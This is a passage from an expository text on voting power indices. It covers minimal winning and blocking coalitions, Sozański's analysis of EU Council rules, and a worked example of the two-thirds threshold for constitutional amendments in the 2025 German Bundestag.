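One defence is that a large player can be a less welcome partner than a small one. In [51; 45, 20, 20, 15], the two players with 20 votes need a third. If they choose the player with 15, all three are critical, but if they choose the player with 45, only the player with 45 is critical. They may well prefer the smaller partner, but that preference does not give the smaller partner more power. The player with 45 votes can win with any one of the others, and even the public good index ranks that player first.

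The other defence is that reversals can warn of a possible fault in the voting rule. Holler and Napel argue that an index that can never show a reversal doesn't help in designing rules that avoid them. In later work, they linked reversals to games that are improper or not strong, which may be faults in a rule. Holler suggests that a game that is both proper and strong may never have a reversal if it has fewer than six players, and leaves the question open for larger games.

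This is true for up to five players. Apart from renaming players and adding dummies, there are only seven such games, and none has a reversal. But it fails with six. The game [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] is proper and strong, and its minimal winning coalitions are:

- the players with 3 and 2 votes
- the player with 3 votes and any two with 1 vote (six coalitions)
- the player with 2 votes and any three with 1 vote (four coalitions)

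The player with 2 votes belongs to five of these, and each player with 1 vote belongs to six. A player with more votes can therefore have a lower index even when neither fault is present. A fault can also be present without this reversal, since a unanimity rule is not strong but gives everyone the same index. Kurz thinks the index is worth keeping and may detect something about a game, but has seen no convincing account of what that is.

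*The cost of getting local monotonicity* (Freixas and Kurz, 2014) identifies a class of games where neither index can misrank anyone. If all players can be ranked by influence and all minimal winning coalitions have the same size, a more influential player always belongs to more of them. When i is at least as influential as j, replacing j with i in a minimal winning coalition that contains j but not i gives another winning coalition of the same size. The new coalition must also be minimal because no smaller coalition wins. The nine blocking pairs of 1958 meet the size condition in the dual game, but the four winning coalitions do not meet it in the original game.

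Freixas and Kurz also try to repair the public good index by mixing it with the Banzhaf index. Giving the Banzhaf index enough weight removes every reversal, but the mixture is then closer to the Banzhaf index than to the public good index.

The choice of list can matter even more than it did in 1958. Holler discusses five people beside a lake, which player 1 can pollute alone and any three of the others can pollute together. The minimal winning coalitions for pollution are player 1 alone and the four groups of three others. Player 1 belongs to one coalition and each of the others to three, so the indices are 1/13 for player 1 and 3/13 for each of the others. Keeping the lake clean takes player 1 and any two of the others. Player 1 belongs to all six of these coalitions and each of the others to three, so the indices are 6/18 for player 1 and 3/18 for each of the others.

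These two rules are duals, so the normalised Banzhaf index is the same for both (11/23 for player 1 and 3/23 for each of the others). Holler suggests that the strange result for pollution may mean we asked the wrong question. With a voting rule, however, it is reasonable to ask both who can pass a proposal and who can stop one, and a passer should not rank last on either question.

### Why small states belong to so many blocking coalitions

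Sozański counted memberships for the Council of the 15-member EU, where a proposal needed 62 of 87 votes to pass and 26 votes could block it. The last three columns divide the minimal blocking coalitions by size.

| Votes | States | Minimal winning | Minimal blocking | Three members | Four members | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | France, Germany, Italy, UK | 674 | 324 | 6 | 153 | 165 |
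| 8 | Spain | 619 | 334 | 6 | 108 | 220 |
| 5 | Belgium, Greece, Netherlands, Portugal | 542 | 489 | 0 | 86 | 403 |
| 4 | Austria, Sweden | 511 | 494 | 0 | 74 | 420 |
| 3 | Denmark, Finland, Ireland | 485 | 485 | 0 | 64 | 421 |
| 2 | Luxembourg | 375 | 375 | 0 | 36 | 339 |

Each figure is for a single state. Memberships in the winning list fall with a state's votes, but on the blocking list Luxembourg belongs to more coalitions than Germany. (Sozański uses the narrow sense of blocking, which makes no difference here because no minimal blocking coalition has enough votes to win.)

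The eleven states with fewer than 10 votes had 47 votes in total. They could not pass a proposal even with one large state, so every winning coalition included at least two of the four largest. But they had far more than the 26 votes needed to block. For example, Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands, Portugal, Austria and Sweden could block with their combined 28 votes, but not if any one of them left. Small states can form many such groups, while a large state needs fewer partners and so has fewer ways to choose them.

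Luxembourg's two figures are equal for a reason. Any coalition in which the lightest player is critical must be minimal, because every heavier member is critical too. Luxembourg's memberships are therefore the same as its swings, which pair up between the lists. (A longer version of this argument covers the states with 3 votes.)

A blocking coalition of six is harder to organise than one of three, so Sozański proposes counting only the small ones. The method is:

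1. For each player, find the size of the smallest minimal blocking coalition that contains the player.
2. Take the largest of these sizes as the limit.
3. Find the proportion of the minimal blocking coalitions within this limit that contain the player.

In the 15-member Council, the limit is four members per coalition. Ten minimal blocking coalitions have three members and 360 have four. Each of the largest states belongs to 159 of these 370 coalitions, or 43%. Spain belongs to 31%, Belgium to 23% and Luxembourg to 10%, so the states now rank in the same order as their votes.

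The Felsenthal index similarly limits which winning coalitions count. It works like the Deegan–Packel index but counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members because, as Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues explain, members of a smaller coalition get larger shares and agree more easily. In the 1958 Council, only FGI counts, so France gets 1/3 and Belgium gets nothing, although Belgium is not a dummy. Sozański's limit avoids this problem because it is high enough to include every player who can help to block.

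### Germany and Poland under the Nice rule

The method works less well for the rule in the Treaty of Nice, which the EU signed in 2001. With 27 members, a proposal needed 255 of 345 votes, at least 14 states and, if any member asked for a check, 62% of the population. The table shows Sozański's counts of minimal blocking coalitions for the six largest states, based on the populations the Council used in 2007. The last column shows the number of four-member coalitions before negotiators added the population condition.

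| State | Votes | Threes | Fours | Fives | Fours without the population condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 29 | 4 | 90 | 651 | 170 |
| France | 29 | 3 | 109 | 663 | 170 |
| UK | 29 | 2 | 128 | 666 | 170 |
| Italy | 29 | 2 | 125 | 678 | 170 |
| Spain | 27 | 1 | 124 | 563 | 140 |
| Poland | 27 | 0 | 136 | 590 | 140 |

Germany belongs to all four minimal blocking coalitions of three members, but among those of four members it appears least often of the six countries, and Poland appears most often. Germany did not lose any ability to block. The population condition allowed it to block with France and the UK, France and Italy, the UK and Italy, or France and Spain. Of the 315 four-member coalitions that had been minimal, 83 contained one of these new threes. Those 83 could still block, but they were no longer minimal because one member had become unnecessary. All 83 included Germany,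 and only four included Poland.

The condition also created three new four-member coalitions, each made up of Germany, the UK, Spain and one of Latvia, Slovenia or Estonia. Sozański rounded the populations to weights that add up to 1,000. With the unrounded figures in the same table, Cyprus would also have been large enough to be the fourth member.

Counting memberships can therefore penalise a player for becoming stronger, and counting only small coalitions does not always prevent this. Under the Nice rule, Malta's smallest minimal blocking coalition has five members, so the size limit is five. Italy then comes first with 41% and Germany fourth with 38%, although Germany had as many votes as Italy and a larger population. Sozański thinks that states other than Malta probably ignored five-member coalitions. Leaving these out makes the problem worse, because Germany then comes last of the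 six.

### Did governments negotiate with small blocking coalitions in mind?

Sozański claims that the history of the Council's voting rules makes sense if governments were trying to secure small blocking coalitions for themselves. The best evidence is the clause that a blocking minority must have at least four members. In 2004, EU leaders agreed to set the population threshold at 65%. Without the clause, that threshold would have created ten blocking coalitions of three members, nine of which included Germany. The clause removed all ten but changed no state's Banzhaf index by more than 0.0001, so a concern with swings can hardly explain why it was added.

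Other direct evidence comes from the Nice treaty, which gives 91 votes as the size of a blocking minority. Politicians also used a simple measure of their own, dividing a state's votes by the number needed to block. When the EU grew to 15 members, smaller states objected to losing the ability to block decisions in groups of three. With British support, they won a compromise under which 23 votes, the old blocking minority, could still delay a decision.

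The evidence for earlier rules is weaker. Sozański infers what governments wanted mostly from the rules they adopted, rather than from records or interviews, and warns that some of the analysis may seem too speculative. The analysis also differs from Rafał Trzaskowski's detailed history, which describes the talks at Nice as long and somewhat chaotic.

Only some of the rules fit the theory. When Greece joined as the tenth member, a quota of 45 out of 63 votes let any two of the four largest states keep blocking together, while a quota of 41 would have ended that ability. But when Spain and Portugal joined, the same four states accepted a quota of 54 out of 76, which did end it. Sozański can say only that community spirit seemed to have won. The theory also doesn't predict that Poland would object to the Lisbon rule more than France did, since by Sozański's measure the widest gap between neighbouring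 states was between Germany and France.

Patterns in the rules can also be accidental. Sozański noticed that the early vote allocations roughly followed the square roots of the populations. Axel Moberg, who has written about the negotiations, told him that nobody at Nice had used this as an argument for square-root weights. The claim seems right for the four-member clause and plausible for Nice, but is a guess for most of the earlier quotas.

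### The order of criticality

Sozański's first step, finding the smallest minimal blocking coalition that contains a player, is useful by itself because the coalition's size is the player's *order of criticality*. Suppose everyone supports a proposal. A player has order k if the player can become critical after k − 1 others leave, but not after fewer. A vetoer has order 1 because it can defeat the proposal alone, and a dummy has no order.

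**A player's order is the size of the smallest minimal blocking coalition that contains the player.** Suppose i belongs to a minimal blocking coalition B. If the other members of B leave, the remaining players still win, because B without i does not block. If i then leaves too, they lose, so i's order is at most the size of B. Conversely, suppose i becomes critical after a group K leaves. Then K and i together block, but K alone does not, so together they contain a minimal blocking coalition that includes i and has at most |K| + 1 members.

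In the 1958 Council, every state except Luxembourg has order 2. The same idea can be applied to any winning coalition, such as the parties in a government, by finding the minimal hitting sets of the minimal winning coalitions inside it.

For a larger example, take ten players with eight minimal winning coalitions, six of them pairs and two with three members:

- **pairs:** 12, 45, 56, 69, 78 and {7, 10}
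- **threes:** 234 and 389

There are 19 minimal blocking coalitions. The smallest is {2, 5, 7, 9}. Of the others, fifteen have five members and three have six. Players 2, 5, 7 and 9 therefore have order 4. The other six players each belong to at least one five-member coalition, so they have order 5.

### Ranking by size first, then by number

The order of criticality leaves many ties. In *Lexicographic Ranking based on Minimal Winning Coalitions*, Aleandri, Fragnelli and Moretti (2022) discuss a tie-breaking method they had developed with Marco Dall'Aglio. It works like Aziz's shortcut for the influence ranking, but uses minimal blocking coalitions. Of two players, the one who belongs to more of these coalitions at the smallest size where their counts differ ranks higher. The table shows this *criticality-based ranking* for the ten players.

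| Rank | Player | Fours | Fives | Sixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 7 (tied) | 1 and 8 (each) | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Player 6 belongs to more minimal blocking coalitions than any other player but ranks fifth, because belonging to one four-player coalition counts for more than belonging to any number of five-player coalitions.

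Four axioms are enough to determine this ranking:

- **Players' anonymity:** Renaming the players does not change the ranking, apart from the names.
- **Dual coalitional anonymity:** The comparison between two players can depend on the sizes of the coalitions that contain just one of them, but not on who the other members are.
- **Dual monotonicity:** If two players are tied, adding minimal blocking coalitions of one size that contain only one of them puts that player ahead.
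- **Independence of higher cardinalities:** If one player is ahead of another, adding minimal blocking coalitions larger than any that already contain either of them does not change this.

Only the last axiom favours small coalitions. Comparing the largest coalitions first would satisfy the other three. The argument for the last axiom is the same as Sozański's, that large blocking coalitions are harder to build. That may not be true in a voting body with well-organised blocs of small members, which would make the axiom hard to justify there.

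Aleandri and colleagues make the same comparison with minimal winning coalitions. They show that the resulting ranking is the only one that satisfies the winning-coalition versions of the second and fourth axioms and agrees with the influence ranking whenever the influence ranking can compare two players. The public good and Deegan–Packel indices fail this last condition.

The ranking agrees with influence. To see why, suppose i is more influential than j, and let k be the smallest size at which exchanging the two changes the list of minimal winning coalitions. Take any coalition of size k on the list that contains j but not i. Replacing j with i gives another winning coalition. If it were not minimal, it would contain a smaller minimal winning coalition that includes i. Exchanging i and j does not change the list at smaller sizes, so putting j back would give a minimal winning coalition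 strictly inside the original one, which is impossible. So i belongs to at least as many coalitions of size k on the list as j does. The numbers cannot be equal, because then the exchange would leave the list unchanged at size k.

Duality preserves the influence ranking, so the winning and blocking versions agree whenever influence ranks all the players. This is true of every weighted game and of the Nice rule, under which the six largest states rank in order of population: Germany, France, the UK, Italy, Spain and Poland. In [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], player 2 now ranks above players 3, 4 and 5 on both lists.

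If influence cannot rank everyone, the two versions may disagree. Aleandri and colleagues give an example with five players:

- **minimal winning:** 123, 124, 125, 134, 345
- **minimal blocking:** 13, 14, 15, 23, 24, 345

Players 2, 3 and 4 each belong to three minimal winning coalitions, all with three members, so they tie on the winning list. On the blocking list, each belongs to two pairs, but players 3 and 4 also belong to the coalition 345, so they rank ahead of player 2.

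## A complete example from the German Bundestag

An amendment to Germany's constitution needs the support of two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, which is 420 of 630. The threshold is a share of all members, not of votes cast, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. This is why a simple game models the rule well. An amendment also needs two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. The lists below cover only the Bundestag's half of this "and" rule.

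The Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025) gives the final result of the February 2025 election:

| Party | Letter | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (Christian Democrats) | C | 208 |
| AfD (far right) | A | 152 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | S | 120 |
| Greens | G | 85 |
| The Left | L | 64 |
| SSW (a party for national minorities) | none | 1 |

The CDU won 164 of the 208 seats and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, won 44. They sit as one parliamentary group, which the rules allow because they have similar aims and never compete in the same state (Bundestag, *Fraktions- und Gruppenstärke*, 2025). For now, each row of the table counts as one player.

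### Computing the two lists

The search from the heaviest player to the lightest takes three steps:

- C and A have 360 seats. Adding S, G or L brings the total to 480, 445 or 424, which gives CAS, CAG and CAL.
- C without A needs all of S, G and L, which gives CSGL with 477 seats. Without the Left, the total is only 414, even with the SSW.
- Without C, the other four large parties must all join. This gives ASGL, with 421 seats.

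Berge's method then turns these five minimal winning coalitions into the minimal blocking coalitions:

| Winning coalition | Sets kept | Set extended | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | | | C, A, S |
| CAG | C, A | S | C, A, SG |
| CAL | C, A | SG | C, A, SGL |
| CSGL | C, SGL | A | C, AS, AG, AL, SGL |
| ASGL | AS, AG, AL, SGL | C | CA, CS, CG, CL, AS, AG, AL, SGL |

We can check the result against the seat counts. A coalition needs 630 − 420 + 1 = 211 seats to block, and the smallest coalition on the final list, AL, has 216. The largest coalition that contains no set on the list, CDU/CSU with the SSW, has 209 and cannot block.

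The game is proper but not strong. The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, have 328 seats, and the AfD, the Greens and the Left together have 301, which is enough for either side to block any amendment but not to pass one.

### Who has power, and how much

The SSW is not in any set on either list, so it is a dummy. There are no vetoers, because no party is in every minimal winning coalition, and no passers, because no party forms one alone.

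Swapping C and A leaves the winning list unchanged, as does any rearrangement of S, G and L. The CDU/CSU therefore gains no influence from having 56 more seats than the AfD, and the SPD gains none from having almost twice as many as the Left. The CDU/CSU is strictly more influential than the SPD, because replacing S with C in ASGL gives a winning coalition, but replacing C with S in CAG gives ASG, which has 357 seats and loses.

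To compute the indices, leave out the SSW and list the distinct unions of minimal winning coalitions with their net numbers:

| Unions | Net number of each | How many contain C | How many contain S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, CAG, CAL | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| CSGL, ASGL | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CASG, CASL, CAGL | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| CASGL | −1 | 1 | 1 |

With five players, a union of three, four or five members adds 4, 2 or 1 times its net number to the Banzhaf score, and 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5 times its net number to the Shapley–Shubik index. For CDU/CSU, the net numbers add up to 3 for unions of three members, 1 − 3 = −2 for four, and −1 for five. For the SPD, the totals for the same sizes are 1, 0 and −1.

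- **CDU/CSU:** the Banzhaf score is 12 − 4 − 1 = 7, and the Shapley–Shubik index is 3/3 − 2/4 − 1/5 = 3/10.
- **SPD:** the Banzhaf score is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3, and the Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3 + 0 − 1/5 = 2/15.

The scores add up to 7 + 7 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 23.

| Party | Share of seats | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 33.0% | 7/23 (30.4%) | 3/10 (30.0%) |
| AfD | 24.1% | 7/23 (30.4%) | 3/10 (30.0%) |
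| SPD | 19.0% | 3/23 (13.0%) | 2/15 (13.3%) |
| Greens | 13.5% | 3/23 (13.0%) | 2/15 (13.3%) |
| The Left | 10.2% | 3/23 (13.0%) | 2/15 (13.3%) |
| SSW | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |

Counting each party's memberships happens to give the same result for minimal winning and minimal blocking coalitions, unlike in the 1958 Council. The public good index is 4/17 each for CDU/CSU and the AfD and 3/17 for each of the other three parties. The Deegan–Packel index is 1/4 for each of the first two and 1/6 for each of the others.

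These rankings apply only to constitutional amendments. For decisions that need an ordinary majority of 316, *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) gives Shapley–Shubik values of 40% for CDU/CSU, 23.3% each for the AfD and the SPD, and 6.7% each for the Greens and the Left. The SPD therefore ranks level with the AfD under an ordinary majority, rather than with the Greens and the Left as it does under the two-thirds rule.

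### How a few seats change the lists

ASGL has only one seat more than it needs, and CDU/CSU is three seats short of blocking alone, so small changes in group sizes can change the lists.

Most departures from the Bundestag don't change how many seats each party holds, because the next candidate on the same party's list normally takes the empty seat. The Bundeswahlleiterin's *Veränderungen im 21. Deutschen Bundestag*, an official list of replacements, shows this happening after the former ministers Annalena Baerbock and Robert Habeck, both Greens, resigned in 2025. But a member who leaves a parliamentary group can keep their seat.

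Two AfD members have left their group this way. One left in May 2025. The group expelled the other, Jan Wenzel Schmidt, in March 2026 after allegations of nepotism, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Karlsruhe prüft Fraktionsausschluss von AfD-Mann Schmidt* (2026). The AfD group now has 150 members, and three members of the Bundestag, including the one from the SSW, belong to no group.

ASGL is therefore down to 419 seats and loses without help, but any one of the three single members can make up the difference. The lists are now:

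- **minimal winning:** CAS, CAG, CAL, CSGL, and ASGL with any one of the three single members (seven coalitions)
- **minimal blocking:** the same eight as before, and CDU/CSU with all three single members, who together have exactly 211 seats

None of the three is a dummy any more, although the SSW still has only one seat. The CDU/CSU is now strictly more influential than the AfD.

The indices have hardly moved. With the two former AfD members as separate players there are 256 coalitions, and only one of them, ASGL with none of the single members, has gone from winning to losing. When that happens to a coalition, each of its members loses one swing and each player outside it gains one:

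| Player | Swings if ASGL wins | Swings now | Normalised Banzhaf now | Shapley–Shubik now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 56 | 57 | 31.0% | 30.4% |
| AfD | 56 | 55 | 29.9% | 29.6% |
| SPD, Greens, the Left (each) | 24 | 23 | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Each single member | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The Federal Constitutional Court is reviewing Schmidt's expulsion (Rath, 2026, *Fraktionsausschluss vor Gericht*) and could reverse the change. If Schmidt returned to the group, ASGL would have exactly 420 seats, the original lists would apply again, and the SSW would again be a dummy.

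Three more seats for CDU/CSU would matter far more. With 211, it would be a vetoer, because all the others together would have only 419. ASGL would drop off the winning list, whichever of the other large parties had lost the seats. CDU/CSU's Shapley–Shubik index would rise from 30% to 50%, while the AfD would have 25% and the SPD, Greens and Left 8.3% each. The Banzhaf shares would be 40% for CDU/CSU, 30% for the AfD and 10% for each of the other three.

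This assumes that parties vote as blocs, which they do not always do. In May 2025, Friedrich Merz needed 316 votes to become chancellor and fell short on the first ballot, although CDU/CSU and SPD had 328 seats. At least 13 of their members must have failed to support him. That ballot was secret, which makes defection easier, but a revolt of the same size would defeat an amendment that relied on CAL or ASGL, though not one backed by CSGL, which has 57 seats to spare.

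CSGL would still have 433 seats if the whole CSU voted no. If the CDU (D) and the CSU (U) are treated as separate players, with the seats each won at the election, the minimal winning coalitions are DAS, DAGL, DAGU, DALU, DSGL and ASGL. The CSU then matters only alongside the CDU, the AfD and either the Greens or the Left. The SPD also becomes more influential than the Greens, because the CDU and the AfD can pass an amendment with the SPD alone but not with the Greens alone.

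### What politicians counted in March 2025

After the election, German politicians and journalists paid most attention to one of the eight minimal blocking coalitions, AL, made up of the AfD and the Left. They called it a *Sperrminorität*, or blocking minority. The two parties are bitter opponents, but they block a proposal whenever both vote no.

CDU/CSU and SPD wanted to amend the constitution to loosen the debt brake, its limit on government borrowing, and had reached an agreement with the Greens. The outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment on 18 March 2025, before the new one was due to meet on 25 March. By the Bundestag's own count, the outgoing parliament had 733 members at the end of its term.

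| | Outgoing Bundestag | New Bundestag |
|---|---|---|
| Seats needed to pass an amendment | 489 | 420 |
| Seats needed to block one | 245 | 211 |
| CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens | 520 | 413 |
| AfD and the Left | 104 | 216 |

A week later, the same three parties would have been seven seats short and would have needed votes from the Left or the AfD. The timing is hard to explain unless they had counted the seats. That timing is stronger evidence that politicians think about small blocking coalitions than most of what Sozański infers from the EU's voting rules.

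In the outgoing Bundestag, CDU/CSU and SPD could also have reached a two-thirds majority with the liberal FDP instead of the Greens. The three had 493 seats together, but the FDP opposed the plan.

### When the other parties refuse to rely on the AfD

By the number of minimal winning coalitions, the AfD is as powerful as CDU/CSU, because each belongs to three of the original five. In practice, the other parties refuse to cooperate with the AfD, a policy Germans call the firewall. For example, the AfD's candidates for vice-president of the Bundestag lost all five ballots held by October 2025, and none received more than 190 votes.

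If the other parties never pass an amendment that depends on AfD votes, we delete every winning coalition that contains A, which leaves only CSGL. For the blocking list, we count the AfD as a certain no by removing A from each set, then delete any set that contains a smaller one on the list. The pairs CA, AS, AG and AL become C, S, G and L, and only these four single parties remain.

Each of the four is now a vetoer, with a quarter of the power on either index, even though CDU/CSU has more than three times as many seats as the Left. The AfD is a dummy in this game, but its seats still count towards the 630. If the threshold were two thirds of the other 478 members, or 319, CDU/CSU and SPD could pass amendments alone.

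This makes amendments difficult even when no party is strongly against them. In September 2026, taz reported that the Greens had proposed a constitutional amendment after CDU/CSU and SPD failed to agree on how to fund climate adaptation. With the firewall in place, the Greens would need both of those parties and the Left.

If CDU/CSU also refused to rely on the Left, no winning coalition would remain. CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens and the SSW have only 414 seats between them, so every amendment would fail.

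The firewall is not absolute, however. In January 2025, the outgoing Bundestag passed a non-binding CDU/CSU motion on migration with AfD votes. The motion was not a constitutional amendment, but it shows that deleting coalitions from the list relies on an assumption about how parties behave, and their behaviour could change even if the voting rule and the seats stay the same.

### Cohesion-sensitive indices

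Instead of deleting a coalition or keeping it, one can treat some coalitions as less likely than others. Pitz and Ferraz give every coalition S a number κ(S), its *cohesion*, which is zero if the coalition cannot form. Player i's value is

Σ a(S) κ(S)ᵇ over the winning coalitions in which i is critical
÷ Σ a(S) κ(S)ᵇ over all coalitions that contain i.

In the Banzhaf version, a(S) is always 1. In the Shapley version, it is the usual Shapley–Shubik weight for a coalition of that size. The exponent b controls how much cohesion matters. Pitz and Ferraz use b = 1 as the standard case. The last step scales the values so they add up to 1. If every coalition has the same cohesion, the results are the normalised Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices.

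Pitz and Ferraz prove that their axioms lead to these formulas, and they checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean. But they acknowledge that the axioms assume cohesion enters as a power κᵇ, so the theorems are not an independent argument for that form.

An example from Pitz and Ferraz shows why an index that accounts for party positions could be useful. After the 1980 election, any two of CDU/CSU, SPD and FDP had a majority, so each had a Shapley–Shubik index of one third. In 1982, the FDP moved to the right and ended its coalition with the SPD to govern with CDU/CSU. When Pitz and Ferraz change the FDP's position to reflect this, the SPD's score on this index falls from 28.5% to 21.8%, with no change in seats. They chose the size of the FDP's move, so the example illustrates the method without testing it.

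For the present Bundestag, they set κ(S) = 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the coalition's most left-wing and most right-wing members on a scale from 0 to 10. A 2019 survey of experts puts the Left at 1.43, the Greens at 3.24, the SPD at 3.62, CDU/CSU at 6.14 and the AfD at 9.24. Pitz and Ferraz apply the index only to the ordinary majority of 316. Using the same positions and formula for constitutional amendments, with the seats won at the election and b = 1, gives these values for the Shapley version:

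| Party | Shapley–Shubik | With ideological distance | With distance, and no coalitions with the AfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 30.0% | 30.1% | 26.8% |
| AfD | 30.0% | 30.2% | 0 |
| SPD | 13.3% | 13.2% | 23.7% |
| Greens | 13.3% | 13.0% | 23.6% |
| The Left | 13.3% | 13.5% | 26.0% |

The last column is odd because CDU/CSU and the Left, which are furthest apart, score higher than the two parties between them, even though CSGL is the only winning coalition left and all four members are equally necessary. In the middle column, the AfD, although the most isolated party, scores slightly higher than CDU/CSU.

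This happens because the formula divides by a different total for each player. Most coalitions that include the Left have low cohesion, so the Left's total is small and CSGL makes up a larger share of it. The same happens in Pitz and Ferraz's results for the 316 majority. With the AfD excluded, the Left scores 7.1% and the Greens 6.5%, although the two are interchangeable under the rule and the Greens are closer to CDU/CSU. Dividing by the same total for every player would remove the problem, and each member of CSGL would then get 25%.

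The index gives a more sensible result when parties are completely excluded. Pitz and Ferraz suppose that nobody in the French National Assembly elected in 2024 will work with either the far-right National Rally or the left-wing alliance. The remaining groups have 243 seats and need 289, so every party's index is zero. Every party's index would also be zero for constitutional amendments in Germany if the other parties excluded both the AfD and the Left.

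The French result depends on treating the left-wing alliance as one player. When Pitz and Ferraz split the alliance and exclude only the National Rally and La France Insoumise, the alliance's most radical party, the remaining parties have 367 seats, enough for a majority.
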